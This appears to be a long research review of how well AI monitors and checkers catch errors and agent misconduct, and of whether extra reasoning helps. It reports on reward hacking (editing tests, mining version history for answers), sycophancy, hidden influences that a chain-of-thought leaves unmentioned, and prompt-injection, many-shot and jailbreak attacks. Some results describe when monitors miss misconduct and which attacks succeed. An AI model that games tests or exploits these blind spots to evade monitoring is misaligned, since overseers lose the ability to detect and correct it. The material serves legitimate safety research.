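Gemini 2.5 Pro comes close to the prediction for independent runs, which means that its few finds were spread over many errors. o3 falls short of its prediction partly because it found none of the 27 duplicated or manipulated figures in any run, though it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs within four runs. If we assume o3 can't detect those figures, the prediction for four independent runs falls from 56% to 49%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in difficulty among the other errors.

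On the same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 4.5% of errors in one run without extended thinking, 5.5% in one run with it, and 14.1% across four runs without it. Repetition helped much more than extended thinking, but the comparison is rough because Son and colleagues did not give the two approaches the same number of tokens. Four runs also produced four sets of false reports. All the models tested date from early 2025, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

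On Dong's scientific code, a single reading caught most defects. Seven more readings raised the catch rate by 11 points and the false-alarm rate by 16 points, from 19.8% to 36.0%, so an operator would gain little from repetition. Some of those false alarms may have been justified. Dong read a sample of 20 and found some real mismatches between the code and its instructions, along with contradictions in the benchmark's instructions, but did not establish which flags pointed to defects. The catch rate is also uncertain, because an outside expert audit found tests in this benchmark that reject correct solutions, so some of the steps labelled defective may be sound.

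The first three model families that Dong tried missed 57 of the 110 defective functions in every reading. Two model raters agreed that for 44 of those 57, the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests expected. If so, what the auditor read contained no usable evidence of those flaws. The classification is only suggestive, because it was made after the results were in and one rater was the AI agent that had run the study. Also, 43 of the 68 functions that the raters classed this way were flagged in at least one reading.

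### Searching for one rare flaw

With only one flaw there is only one p_i, so the simple formula should work well. Security researcher Heelan describes such a case in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had found a memory-safety flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server by hand and wanted to know whether o3 could find it too. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of the relevant code 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66, and produced a false report in 28 (his counts add up to 102).

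With an 8% chance of finding the flaw in each run, an operator needs 28 runs for a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Those runs would also produce about eight false reports. A majority vote would almost never find the flaw, because the most common verdict was that the code had no bug.

When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all of the server's command handlers, it found the known flaw in only 1 run of 100. At that rate, an operator would need about 230 runs for a 90% chance of finding it. But in the other reports, Heelan found a real flaw he had not known about. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

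Repeated readings worked here as a way to search for flaws, with an expert checking the results, but they would not have worked as an automatic verdict. If sound code drew false reports at a similar rate, a rule that flagged code whenever any of 28 readings reported a flaw would flag almost every piece of code.

### Stable findings and unstable extras

Some models are far more consistent about the flaws they do find. The clearest figures come from *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), in which the security company Snyk had language models repeat identical scans five times and compared their reports with its own scanner's findings. Of 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of 161 reports that matched nothing, only 22 appeared in all five, and 80 appeared in just one.

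From these counts, an average run contains about 71 unmatched reports. Pooling five runs more than doubles that number but adds at most 14% to the matched findings, so the any-flag rule would be a poor choice. Keeping only reports that appear in at least three runs would remove 104 of the 161 unmatched reports and at most 24 of the 158 matched ones.

This is the opposite of what Heelan's case suggests, because p_i differs between the two. The models in Snyk's test found certain flaws nearly every time, so voting kept them. The kernel flaw turned up once in a dozen runs, so voting would have discarded it along with the false reports. An operator could use voting for routine flaws and send one-off reports to a separate check.

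Snyk's figures are weaker because the reference was a scanner that Snyk sells. A report that doesn't match the scanner's findings may describe a real flaw that the scanner missed, and the counts omit flaws that neither the scanner nor any model found.

### Does a different model see different flaws?

If a model misses the same errors each time it reads a text, a second model might catch some of them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors in total. The model that had written the texts, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed them in fresh sessions, and GPT-5.4 also reviewed them. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by each model found 56.7%.

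The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of its gain may have come from using a better reviewer for this task. The overlap in findings also suggests that models differ only modestly in which errors they miss. Of the errors that either of two sessions found, both found 52.2% when the model was the same and 37% to 46% when the models differed.

Single reviews by the original model scored an F1 of only 28.6 out of 100, so they probably also contained many reports that matched no planted error. The records for that model are weak too, because an AI session transcribed them without keeping the raw output, and Song excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

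Dong's results show that using a variety of models can increase false alarms. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48.2% of the defective functions and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones, compared with 30.0% and 16.0% for eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra. A high-reasoning model did about as well with four readings as GPT-5.6 Terra did with eight, catching 32.7% of the defective functions and flagging 10.7% of the correct ones. Dong cautions that no paired comparison establishes both the higher detection rate and the lower false-alarm rate.

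Sampling settings also matter. One auditor in Dong's study ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Its verdict changed between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective functions, so seven of its eight readings added almost nothing.

Changing the instructions can help as much as repeating the reading. Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover. On a subset of 56 defective functions, the auditor then flagged 25 in a single reading, up from 10. The share of correct functions it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, but with so few items that increase could be chance.

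*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of language models that review hardware designs, recommends combining different models over resampling one. It also recommends settling disagreements by simulating the design, which provides new evidence. The models it tested rarely missed bugs, and their main problem was that they often rejected correct designs. Rejecting a design whenever any reading flags a bug would have made that problem worse.

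The formulas above don't apply when a model rereads its own earlier review, because the second reading includes the first as input. In an earlier report that was not peer reviewed, Song found that a second round in the same session increased false positives by 62% without improving recall.

### Proofs: smaller pieces and checks on the complaints

Mathematical proofs suit the any-flag rule because one real error invalidates a proof. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) rejected a proof if any reading found a flaw. On 300 human-graded proofs of olympiad problems, the rule's performance improved steadily as they added readings, while the performance of majority voting barely changed.

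They also tried a progressive version, in which the model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. The table gives a balanced F1 score, which here combines the catch rate with the share of sound proofs that the checker passes. The token counts are weighted by price, so an input token counts for less than an output token.

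| Method | GPT-5-mini: score | GPT-5-mini: tokens | Qwen3-30B: score | Qwen3-30B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.78 | 2,976 | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Twelve readings, any flag | 0.87 | 35,676 | 0.77 | 40,666 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 0.85 | 7,147 | 0.79 | 11,680 |

With GPT-5-mini, the progressive method achieved most of the improvement of twelve readings while using a fifth of the tokens. The step-by-step mathematics test in the first section showed a similar advantage over eight votes. Looking closely at part of the proof seems to reveal errors that rereading the whole would miss. Both repetition and the progressive method improved GPT-5-mini more per token than making it reason for longer.

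Catching more flawed proofs also meant rejecting more sound ones. One reading by GPT-5-mini rejected 7.7% of sound proofs and, judging by its score, caught about 68% of flawed ones. The progressive method rejected 14.3% and caught 84.2%. If twelve readings had been independent, they would have rejected about 62% of sound proofs, but a balanced F1 of 0.87 is possible only if the actual readings rejected 23% or fewer. Correlation between readings limits how many flawed proofs they catch, but it also kept them from rejecting more sound ones.

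Some rejections of proofs officially labeled correct were justified. Huang and colleagues examined 20 such proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and judged that it had found a critical error in 10, a minor error in 6, and no valid error in 4. For the weaker Qwen3-30B, they judged 18 of 20 complaints to be nonsense. An any-flag rule is therefore much more useful with a checker whose complaints are usually sound. The researchers reviewed these cases themselves and had an interest in vindicating their method, but that bias would not easily explain the difference between the two models.

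Another option is to check each reported problem before acting on it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to label proofs automatically for training. A verifier wrote several independent analyses of each proof. When an analysis reported a problem, a second round of checks, called meta-verification, decided by vote whether the problem was real. The proof received a low score only if enough of the reported problems were confirmed. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one.

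In the earlier example, suppose the second check confirms 90% of real complaints and 10% of false ones. Each reading's effective catch rate falls from 30% to 27%, and its effective false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. Five readings with the any-flag rule then catch about 79% of flaws with about 1% false alarms. The 90% and 10% are invented figures, and the calculation assumes independence throughout. The approach is still attractive because it applies voting to a question the model usually gets right, which is where voting helps.

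To solve the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues kept revising proofs until one passed all 64 checks or they had completed 16 rounds. If each check independently had a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, only 27% of sound proofs would pass all 64. That loss is tolerable when the system can write another proof, but not when a monitor's rejection blocks a user's work.

Human experts judged that the system had completely solved 11 of 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam competition. This is good evidence that the procedure as a whole works, but it doesn't show how much the checks contributed, because Shao and colleagues do not report how the catch rate changes with the number of readings.

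OpenAI's earlier CriticGPT used multiple samples differently. McAleese and colleagues ranked its candidate critiques by a learned quality score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their role was similar to that of meta-verification.

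### What a reference answer does to the score

Many tests of flaw-finding give the checker the correct final answer, as two of the judge studies in the previous section did. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues tested whether this helps a monitor check reasoning in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. The errors were natural because three frontier models had written the solutions. Labels for the first false step came from physicists and from a debate between AI models, and the lead author resolved disagreements.

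Eight monitors read the solutions with and without the reference answer. With it, their average catch rate rose from 61.9% to 83.6%, and their false-alarm rate fell from 34.5% to 24.3%. The gain in catch rate came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the rate rose by 30 points. On the 24 solutions that had a right final answer but an error in the reasoning, the catch rate fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance.

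A program that only compared final answers would have scored better overall than the average monitor that had the reference, but it would have caught none of those 24 solutions.

Comparing different solutions leaves room for other explanations, so Yeadon and colleagues also kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the reference. They took 82 flawed solutions with wrong final answers and told seven monitors that each solution's own wrong conclusion was the certified answer. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference.

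The false reference misled strong monitors too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these solutions without a reference and 19.2% with the false one. In 177 cases across the seven monitors, a monitor located the first error exactly when it had no reference. The monitors passed the solution in only 2 of those cases when given a true reference, but in 98 when given the false one.

When the team made the reverse change and gave monitors a wrong reference for 50 sound solutions, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

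Trusting a reliable reference answer isn't necessarily irrational, because the reference is good evidence. But a catch rate measured with a reference answer mixes two abilities, checking an argument and comparing its conclusion with the reference, and a monitor will often have no trustworthy conclusion to compare against. In cases of sabotage or cheating, the output may look acceptable even though the process behind it is not. This study tested monitors only on ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't measure how well they would detect deliberate concealment.

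Wrong references also occur without anyone planting them. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the benchmark and judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16. Repeated readings offer little protection because every reading receives the same bad reference and is biased in the same direction.

A fair test of flaw-finding therefore needs a condition in which monitors don't see the answer, and a separate result for flaws that the conclusion does not reveal. It should also check that the monitor found the actual flaw. When given the true reference, monitors flagged 83.6% of flawed solutions but named the correct first error in only 37.9%.

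That difference matters most under an any-flag rule, because each extra reading is another chance to flag a flawed item for the wrong reason. In Dong's test of short functions, eight readings flagged 16% of correct functions. If false complaints were equally common on defective functions and independent of whether the real defect was found, the readings would have found the real defect in only about 17% of them, not 30%.

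## Does extra reasoning help monitors notice misconduct by AI agents?

An AI agent's monitor reads a record of the commands the agent ran, the files it changed, the replies it got and sometimes its chain of thought. The monitor must tell misconduct from ordinary work. An agent can carry out every step correctly and still misbehave if the steps serve an improper purpose, so the monitor can't just look for a wrong step, as it could when checking a proof.

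Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and pass a set of tests. It edits the program, but a test fails, and it then edits the test. That edit might correct an outdated test, or it might hide the failure without fixing the bug. Hiding the failure would be *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A monitor with time to reason could reread the task description, work out what the test should check, and compare that with the edit.

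It is hard to say how much extra reasoning helps in practice, because very few experiments change only the monitor's compute. Most also change its instructions, the evidence it receives or the model itself.

### Asking for evidence as well as a verdict

*AutoMonitor-Bench* contains 1,505 pairs of responses to questions, coding tasks and reasoning problems. Each pair answers the same request once with misbehaviour and once without. The misbehaviour falls into three categories:

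- **Safety and permission violations**, such as complying with a harmful request or writing insecure code.
- **Sycophancy and bias**, where a cue in the prompt, such as a user's confident but wrong opinion, changes the answer.
- **Specification gaming**, where the response exploits a loophole in how someone will evaluate it.

Most responses are tens to a few thousand tokens long, shorter than many agents' records. The researchers used two main prompts. In one, they asked only for a verdict. In the other, they also asked for the type of misbehaviour, its severity and exact quotations as evidence. The table shows the results for four monitors, with the paper's miss rates converted to catch rates.

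| Monitor | Caught, bare verdict | Caught, with quotations | False alarms, bare verdict | False alarms, with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 75% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 87% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 93% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 80% | 39% | 36% |

All four monitors caught more misbehaviour when they had to quote evidence, but for three of them the false-alarm rate rose more than the detection rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection rate rose by 8 points and its false-alarm rate by 22. Only Qwen3-14B got better at telling misbehaviour from harmless responses. Misconduct is much rarer in real traffic than in this benchmark, where its rate is 50%, so even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table would make a monitor useless in practice.

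These results do not isolate the effect of extra reasoning. The required output format puts the verdict before the quotations, so a model that answers directly gives its verdict before it quotes any evidence. The longer prompt also broadens the question from misbehaviour itself to include features that could reduce safety or reliability, which could explain many of the additional false alarms.

Quotations helped least with sycophancy and bias. DeepSeek-V3 caught slightly less of it with quotations (63%, down from 67%), and Qwen3-14B still missed 41%. The researchers suggest that this kind of influence is spread through a response, leaving no single passage to quote. They kept only cases in which the model had answered correctly without the cue and wrongly with it, so every sycophantic answer in the benchmark is also incorrect. A monitor could therefore find a reason for suspicion by solving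 the problem itself, and longer reasoning ought to help it do so.

Two pairs of models in the benchmark come closer to testing the effect of extra reasoning. The version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering missed markedly less misbehaviour than the version that doesn't, but the two were also trained differently, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference. DeepSeek's reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3.1 had similar miss rates. Across the 22 monitors in the study, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54 between miss and false-alarm rates), so a lower miss rate may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag.

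### Showing the monitor more, or having it do more

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave nine agents 52 malicious tasks to carry out on a computer, such as leaking private files or disabling a firewall. Four language models each served as the monitor, judging the agent at every step. A flag at any step marked the whole task as malicious. This is the any-flag rule applied to successive steps instead of repeated readings.

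In one condition the monitor saw only the agent's actions. In the other, which the paper labels "CoT", it also saw the agent's reasoning and the instruction the agent had received. The monitor had more evidence in this second condition, but the label could mislead a reader into thinking that it reasoned more. Some of the extra evidence was very direct, because the instructions often stated the malicious purpose.

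In one example, an agent copied a user's pictures to another folder. The monitor judged this harmless when it saw only the commands. It flagged the task when it also saw the instruction, which described a covert transfer for later theft, and the agent's notes on it. More evidence could also mislead the monitor. When an agent overloaded a computer's processor and shut the machine down, the monitor flagged the task from the commands alone, but mistook it for a legitimate stress test after also reading the agent's reasoning.

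Averaged over all monitors and agents, the catch rate was 77% with the added evidence and 65% without it. But the actions-only condition left out every task the agent refused immediately, because there were no actions to read, so for agents that often refused, the two rates cover different sets of tasks. The table groups the agents by how often they refused and averages the published rates over the four monitors.

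| Agent | Tasks refused | Caught with instruction and reasoning | Caught from actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 76% | 73% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2% | 65% | 69% |
| Six other agents | 10–56% | 78% | 62% |

The extra evidence raised the catch rate by an average of only 2.5 points for the three agents that almost never refused, but appeared to raise it by more than 16 points for the other six. Some of that larger gain may be real, since the agents also differ in how they write about their plans. Still, the overall figure of 12 points probably overstates how much the instruction and reasoning contribute.

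Tian and colleagues separately tested giving the monitor more compute, using the hierarchical summarisation that Sumers and colleagues developed at Anthropic. For one agent, Claude Sonnet 4, this improved on the monitor that already had access to the agent's reasoning. They report an improvement of up to 13% but don't specify whether this means percentage points. Either way, that is five to seven more of the 52 tasks. The gain was larger with Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

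So the summaries may have helped the monitor more than the agent's reasoning did, but the comparison is weak because one figure is the best result on a single agent and the other is an average over nine. Summarising also let the monitor see the steps together, which is different from thinking longer about each one.

Every task was malicious, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate for either change. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four monitors, had the highest catch rate when the monitors were given the agent's reasoning, but without a false-alarm rate it is hard to tell whether it was better at recognizing misconduct or just flagged more records.

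Another way to give monitors more evidence is to show them other runs for comparison. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a collection of 517 simulated coding conversations, of which 249 are honest and the rest contain reward hacks. An AI agent wrote the conversations with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The monitors read each conversation either by itself or in a group of up to ten conversations.

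GPT-5.2 scored 45% on isolated conversations and 63% on groups. The paper calls this score a detection rate, but it is an average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest conversations, so it also reflects false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of the two, so 45% is poor for a model running at high reasoning effort.

All the monitors ran at a high reasoning setting, so a change of setting can't explain the improvement. Although reading ten conversations takes more compute than reading one, most of the benefit probably comes from seeing what normal work looks like. Deshpande and colleagues found that adding more honest conversations to a group made the hacks easier to detect. If an operator has several runs of the same task, showing them to the monitor together might therefore work better than having it think longer about each.

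The models also had much more trouble with hacks that depend on the code's meaning than with hacks visible in its form, whereas human reviewers handled both well. High reasoning effort did not close that gap.

### Influences that the agent's text does not mention

Each of these methods relies on the record containing some sign of misconduct. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested what happens when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention what changed its behaviour. They asked seven reasoning models to make a decision, then asked again with an irrelevant detail added to the prompt. For instance, a user choosing between two flights might mention that one airline had been criticised for its treatment of workers.

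The researchers ran each task with and without the detail, so they knew when it had changed the outcome. A GPT-5 monitor then read the model's reasoning and judged whether the detail had played a part. This task was unusually easy because the monitor's prompt specified which detail to look for.

In the *implicit* version, the user mentioned the detail in passing, while in the *explicit* version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. In everyday choices, the monitor caught 62% of explicit cases but only 16% of implicit ones. On hard multiple-choice questions, where the hidden influence was a pattern in the position of the correct answers to earlier examples, it caught 60% of explicit cases and 19% of implicit ones.

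The gap was much smaller when models rated essays or job candidates (68% and 57%), and it almost disappeared when they chose software libraries for a coding task (94% and 93%). In the coding task, the models usually wrote about the detail openly.

An instruction to hide something makes it easier to find because the model reasons about the instruction, and that reasoning appears in the text. A casual remark can affect a decision without the model writing anything about it.

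Duzan and Stickland gave the same reasoning to four other monitors to check whether a better monitor would catch the missed cases. Two used different models. The other two used GPT-5 with new instructions, one asking for a free-form step-by-step analysis and the other requiring the monitor to quote relevant passages before judging. The table shows the share of implicit cases each monitor caught, and the share that five monitors with these catch rates would have caught together if their misses had been independent.

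| Monitor | Everyday choices | Multiple choice | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original instructions | 16% | 19% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 14% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 20% | 94% |
| GPT-5, step-by-step analysis | 23% | 19% | 93% |
| GPT-5, quotations first | 4% | 18% | 79% |
| Any of the five | 27% | 21% | 95% |
| Any of five, if independent | 53% | 63% | over 99% |

Combining five varied monitors caught only 2 percentage points more of the multiple-choice cases than the original monitor. On everyday choices, it caught 11 points more, but the gain would have been 37 points if the monitors' misses had been independent. These monitors differed in both model and instructions, so having one monitor reread the cases would probably add even less. The ensembles have no published false-alarm rates, and some of the extra catches may be lucky guesses.

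Additional readings helped more when the text contained a trace. In the explicit version of the everyday choices, the any-flag rule raised the catch rate from 62% to 88%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 83%.

The step-by-step instructions are the closest thing to a test of longer reasoning. They raised GPT-5's catch rate by 7 points on everyday choices but did not raise it on the other two tasks. They also left out the original criteria for what counts as influence, so the 7-point gain may not come from reasoning. The original monitor was limited to 2,048 tokens per check, and the study doesn't show what a much larger budget would do.

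Human readers would probably not do much better. In a blind check, a person read 40 implicit cases that the original monitor had missed, ten from each type of task, and saw signs of influence in only one. This is strong evidence that most of the misses occurred because the text lacked visible signs of influence, not because the monitor overlooked them. For three of the seven models, the monitor had only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some clues, but it also missed most cases where it had the full text.

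The monitor did much better when the agent had to write more down. In a variant of the everyday choices, the agent could connect the detail to one of the options only by tracing a chain of company ownership through at least six links, so its reasoning had to include the chain. On the choices that the team could rewrite this way, the same monitor's catch rate rose from 12% to 51%, a gain of 39 points, compared with 11 points from adding four more monitors.

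A developer can also make the problem worse unintentionally. When the team told models to base their choices on practical factors such as price and timing, the monitor's catch rate on implicit cases fell from 16% to 5%. The instruction removed the detail from the models' explanations, but the detail still changed about 42% of their choices, almost exactly the same share as before.

An operator who suspects this kind of influence could do as the researchers did and run the agent again without the detail. That also takes additional compute, but it produces new evidence, not just another reading of what the operator already has. For reward hacks that an agent's reasoning does not reveal, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports that a related method, which measures the agent's own reasoning effort, was effective on mathematics and coding tasks with planted loopholes.

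### When nobody has told the monitor what to look for

A deployed monitor usually lacks the help that the GPT-5 monitor had, because nobody knows in advance which misconduct will occur. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software. One agent searched the project's version history, which happened to contain the finished fix. The researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the exploit and asked again, the model immediately recognised the problem.

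The evidence was the same both times. The monitor lacked the idea that looking through the history, which ordinary programmers do all the time, could be cheating. This is only one case, and the judge saw the action without the rest of the run, so the result can't show how often monitors miss new kinds of misconduct. More reasoning might have led the model to check whether the history contained the answer, but Zhong and colleagues did not test that.

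Training a monitor on one kind of misconduct doesn't reliably help it notice others. *AutoMonitor-Bench* trained a small monitor to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%.

Examples in the prompt have mixed effects too. Zhong and colleagues tested four monitors on coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. The basic prompt already included an instruction to look for cheating and a rule that changing the tests was never acceptable. A longer version added six examples of cheating with explanations. The table shows how much cheating each monitor caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

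| Monitor | Reasoning | Basic prompt | With six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | no separate setting | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | no separate setting | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | none | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | high | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The reasoning monitor was the best of the four with the basic prompt, but it lost 28 points when given examples and fell below the smaller model, which did no reasoning. Zhong and colleagues suggest that examples may make a strong monitor focus on particular patterns and rely less on its own judgement. The team tried only one set of examples, so another set might do less damage. Because the two GPT-5.4 models differ in size as well as reasoning, the 15-point gap between them under the basic prompt doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning.

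Hodoscope, the team's own tool, uses compute to help a person find suspicious behaviour. A language model writes a short summary of every action, leaving out details such as file names. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar actions get similar lists. The tool then compares groups of runs, such as those of two different agents, and highlights actions that are much more common in one group. The person decides whether the difference is misconduct.

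On three collections of runs, reviewers following the tool's ranking would find a confirmed case of cheating after reviewing 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 if they picked actions at random. The tool also led the team to a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a coding benchmark whose version history contained the original solutions. After the maintainers closed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

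The strength of the models mattered little. With GPT-4o-mini writing the summaries and a different model placing them, reviewers would still find the first case within about four actions. Processing 11,855 actions with the stronger models cost about $35, or roughly 0.3 cents each. Much like the improvement on TRACE, the tool's advantage seems to come from comparing many runs rather than from careful reasoning about any one action. The tool would help less with misconduct that is equally common in every group or so rare that it forms no visible cluster.

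### Do harmful-content classifiers benefit from reasoning?

Many services use a *guard model*, a small classifier that checks a user's request and the AI system's reply for harmful content. This text is usually much shorter than an agent's record, but the guard model also has difficulty with harms that its training did not cover. *RSafe* (2025) argues that reasoning should help, because a model that can analyse an unfamiliar case need not have memorised every kind of misuse. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes a growing number of guard models built on this idea, including R2-Guard, GuardReasoner and RSafe.

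The reported improvements are large. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guard models on 127,000 examples with 460,000 written reasoning steps. Across 13 benchmarks, their 8-billion-parameter model beat LLaMA Guard 3, an ordinary guard model of the same size, by 20.84% in average F1, and GPT-4o with a chain of thought by 5.74%.

The models in the LLaMA Guard 3 comparison differ in training data as well as reasoning, so we can't attribute the 20.84% difference to extra compute during the check. In the other comparison, GPT-4o also reasons, so the smaller model's lead must come from something else, most likely its specialised training. The tests of reasoning in judges in an earlier section kept the model fixed and found much smaller gains on safety items. A direct test of the argument for reasoning guards would run one trained guard model with reasoning on and off, on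 harms absent from its training data.

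## What did OpenAI's 2025 experiments on compute and robustness show?

OpenAI published experiments with much of that design in January 2025, although the models it tested were not guards. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied how long the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while attackers tried to make them misbehave.

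The usual defence against such attacks is *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks. This is expensive, and developers can only train against attacks they know about. Making models larger had done little to improve robustness. A defence that an operator could strengthen by raising a setting would therefore be useful, especially against attacks nobody had foreseen. To test for such a defence, the team did no adversarial training for its tasks and told the models nothing about the attacks.

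The team also varied the attacker's resources, because a defence that stops a weak attacker may fail against a determined one. They measured *many-shot attacks*, which fill part of the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour, by their length in tokens. An automated attacker, a language model that learns from its failed attempts, could try up to 25 times. For *soft-token attacks*, which alter the numerical form of the input and need access to the model's internals, the team counted optimisation steps.

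| Task | A successful attack | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with injected text | The model gives the attacker's answer | Success falls towards zero |
| Web pages with injected instructions | The model writes the attacker's chosen word | Success falls to zero in most settings |
| Clear rules from OpenAI's own specification | The model breaks the rule | Success falls |
| Altered images | The model names the wrong object | Success falls a little |
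| Misuse requests with known jailbreaks | The answer helps with the misuse | Robustness score rises |
| Misuse requests that the attacker may rewrite | The answer helps with the original request | Little evidence of benefit |

### Tasks with a clear right answer

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem. It was instructed to ignore a marked passage, the only part of the prompt the attacker controlled. The attacker succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as a fixed number or the right answer plus one. Longer many-shot attacks worked more often, but for any given length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model used more compute.

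One published chain of thought shows how reasoning can help. The model noticed that the examples all pointed to the same answer and considered following them. It then worked out that they were inside the passage it should ignore, and did the multiplication itself.

A small increase in reasoning can make a model easier to exploit. When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low compute, worked more often as compute increased, and then worked less often as compute increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because the model had to be able to solve the problem before it could give the attacker's answer.

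The results for the automated attacker need more caution. The plots show how much compute the model used over a series of attempts, and each series ended at the attacker's first success. If the plotted compute is a total, series in which the attacker succeeded early would show less compute because they were shorter, which would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

Ordinary customers can't make soft-token attacks, but these attacks suggest what a very powerful attacker could do. More reasoning helped in nearly all of these tests, yet an attacker with enough soft tokens still succeeded often at the compute levels tested. In one example, the model solved the problem, noted that it should ignore the marked text, repeated the right answer and then gave the attacker's number. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a monitor's verdict follows from its chain of thought.

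The web test was more realistic. The model had to answer a factual question from a page that contained both the right answer and instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called *prompt injection*. More compute reduced attack success to zero in most settings. In a harder version, the model read a sequence of web results with the injection in the last one. Attack success again approached zero above a certain amount of compute, and raising the number of injections from 1 to 256 made little difference. But the web tests did not use the automated attacker, so they provide little evidence about attacks that adapt to the defence.

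Images were a partial exception. The team tested a version of o1 on pictures that other researchers had subtly altered to fool Google's Bard model. Zaremba and colleagues say robustness improved consistently with compute, but McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, interpret the same results as a plateau, because attack success fell only from 46% to 39%. Accuracy on the unaltered pictures also rose, so part of the seven-point drop probably comes from better image recognition in general.

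McDonald and colleagues argue that extra compute mainly helps models that are already fairly robust. A model has to understand an altered input before it can apply a rule to it, and that ability comes from training. Longer reasoning did little to make one open model more robust until the researchers retrained its image-processing component on adversarial examples.

### Misuse requests

The StrongREJECT benchmark combines requests that a model should refuse with *jailbreaks*, which are known techniques for getting around a refusal. The OpenAI team used 60 requests that violated the company's policies and 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers. For each request, the team averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of responses, or three to four out of 35.

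This demanding measure approximates an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best on each request. A model that responds safely to 31 jailbreaks and fails completely on four would average 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, but would score 0 on the worst 10%. The team tested o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 this way, and all three became more robust almost steadily as they used more compute.

But when the automated attacker could write its own version of each request, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute, and the team found little evidence that more reasoning helped. More compute also did not seem to help against many-shot attacks on a reworded set of requests. Those attacks succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording.

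### Unclear policies or a mismatched grader?

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this split to how clear the rules are. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, and in the web test, people agreed with the automatic grader every time about whether the attack had worked. With misuse requests, people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. If the policy is unclear about whether the model may answer, longer reasoning can't resolve the ambiguity, and an attacker can look for requests that the policy doesn't clearly cover.

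Another reason the team gives, which is easy to confuse with unclear policy, is that the grader compared each answer with the original misuse request, but the model was responding to the rewritten one. In one example from the appendix, the grader counted a general description of how people have plagiarised academic work as help with wrongdoing, but the team saw nothing illegal in it. In such a case, the policy could be clear and the model could have followed it correctly, so more reasoning would not change the score.

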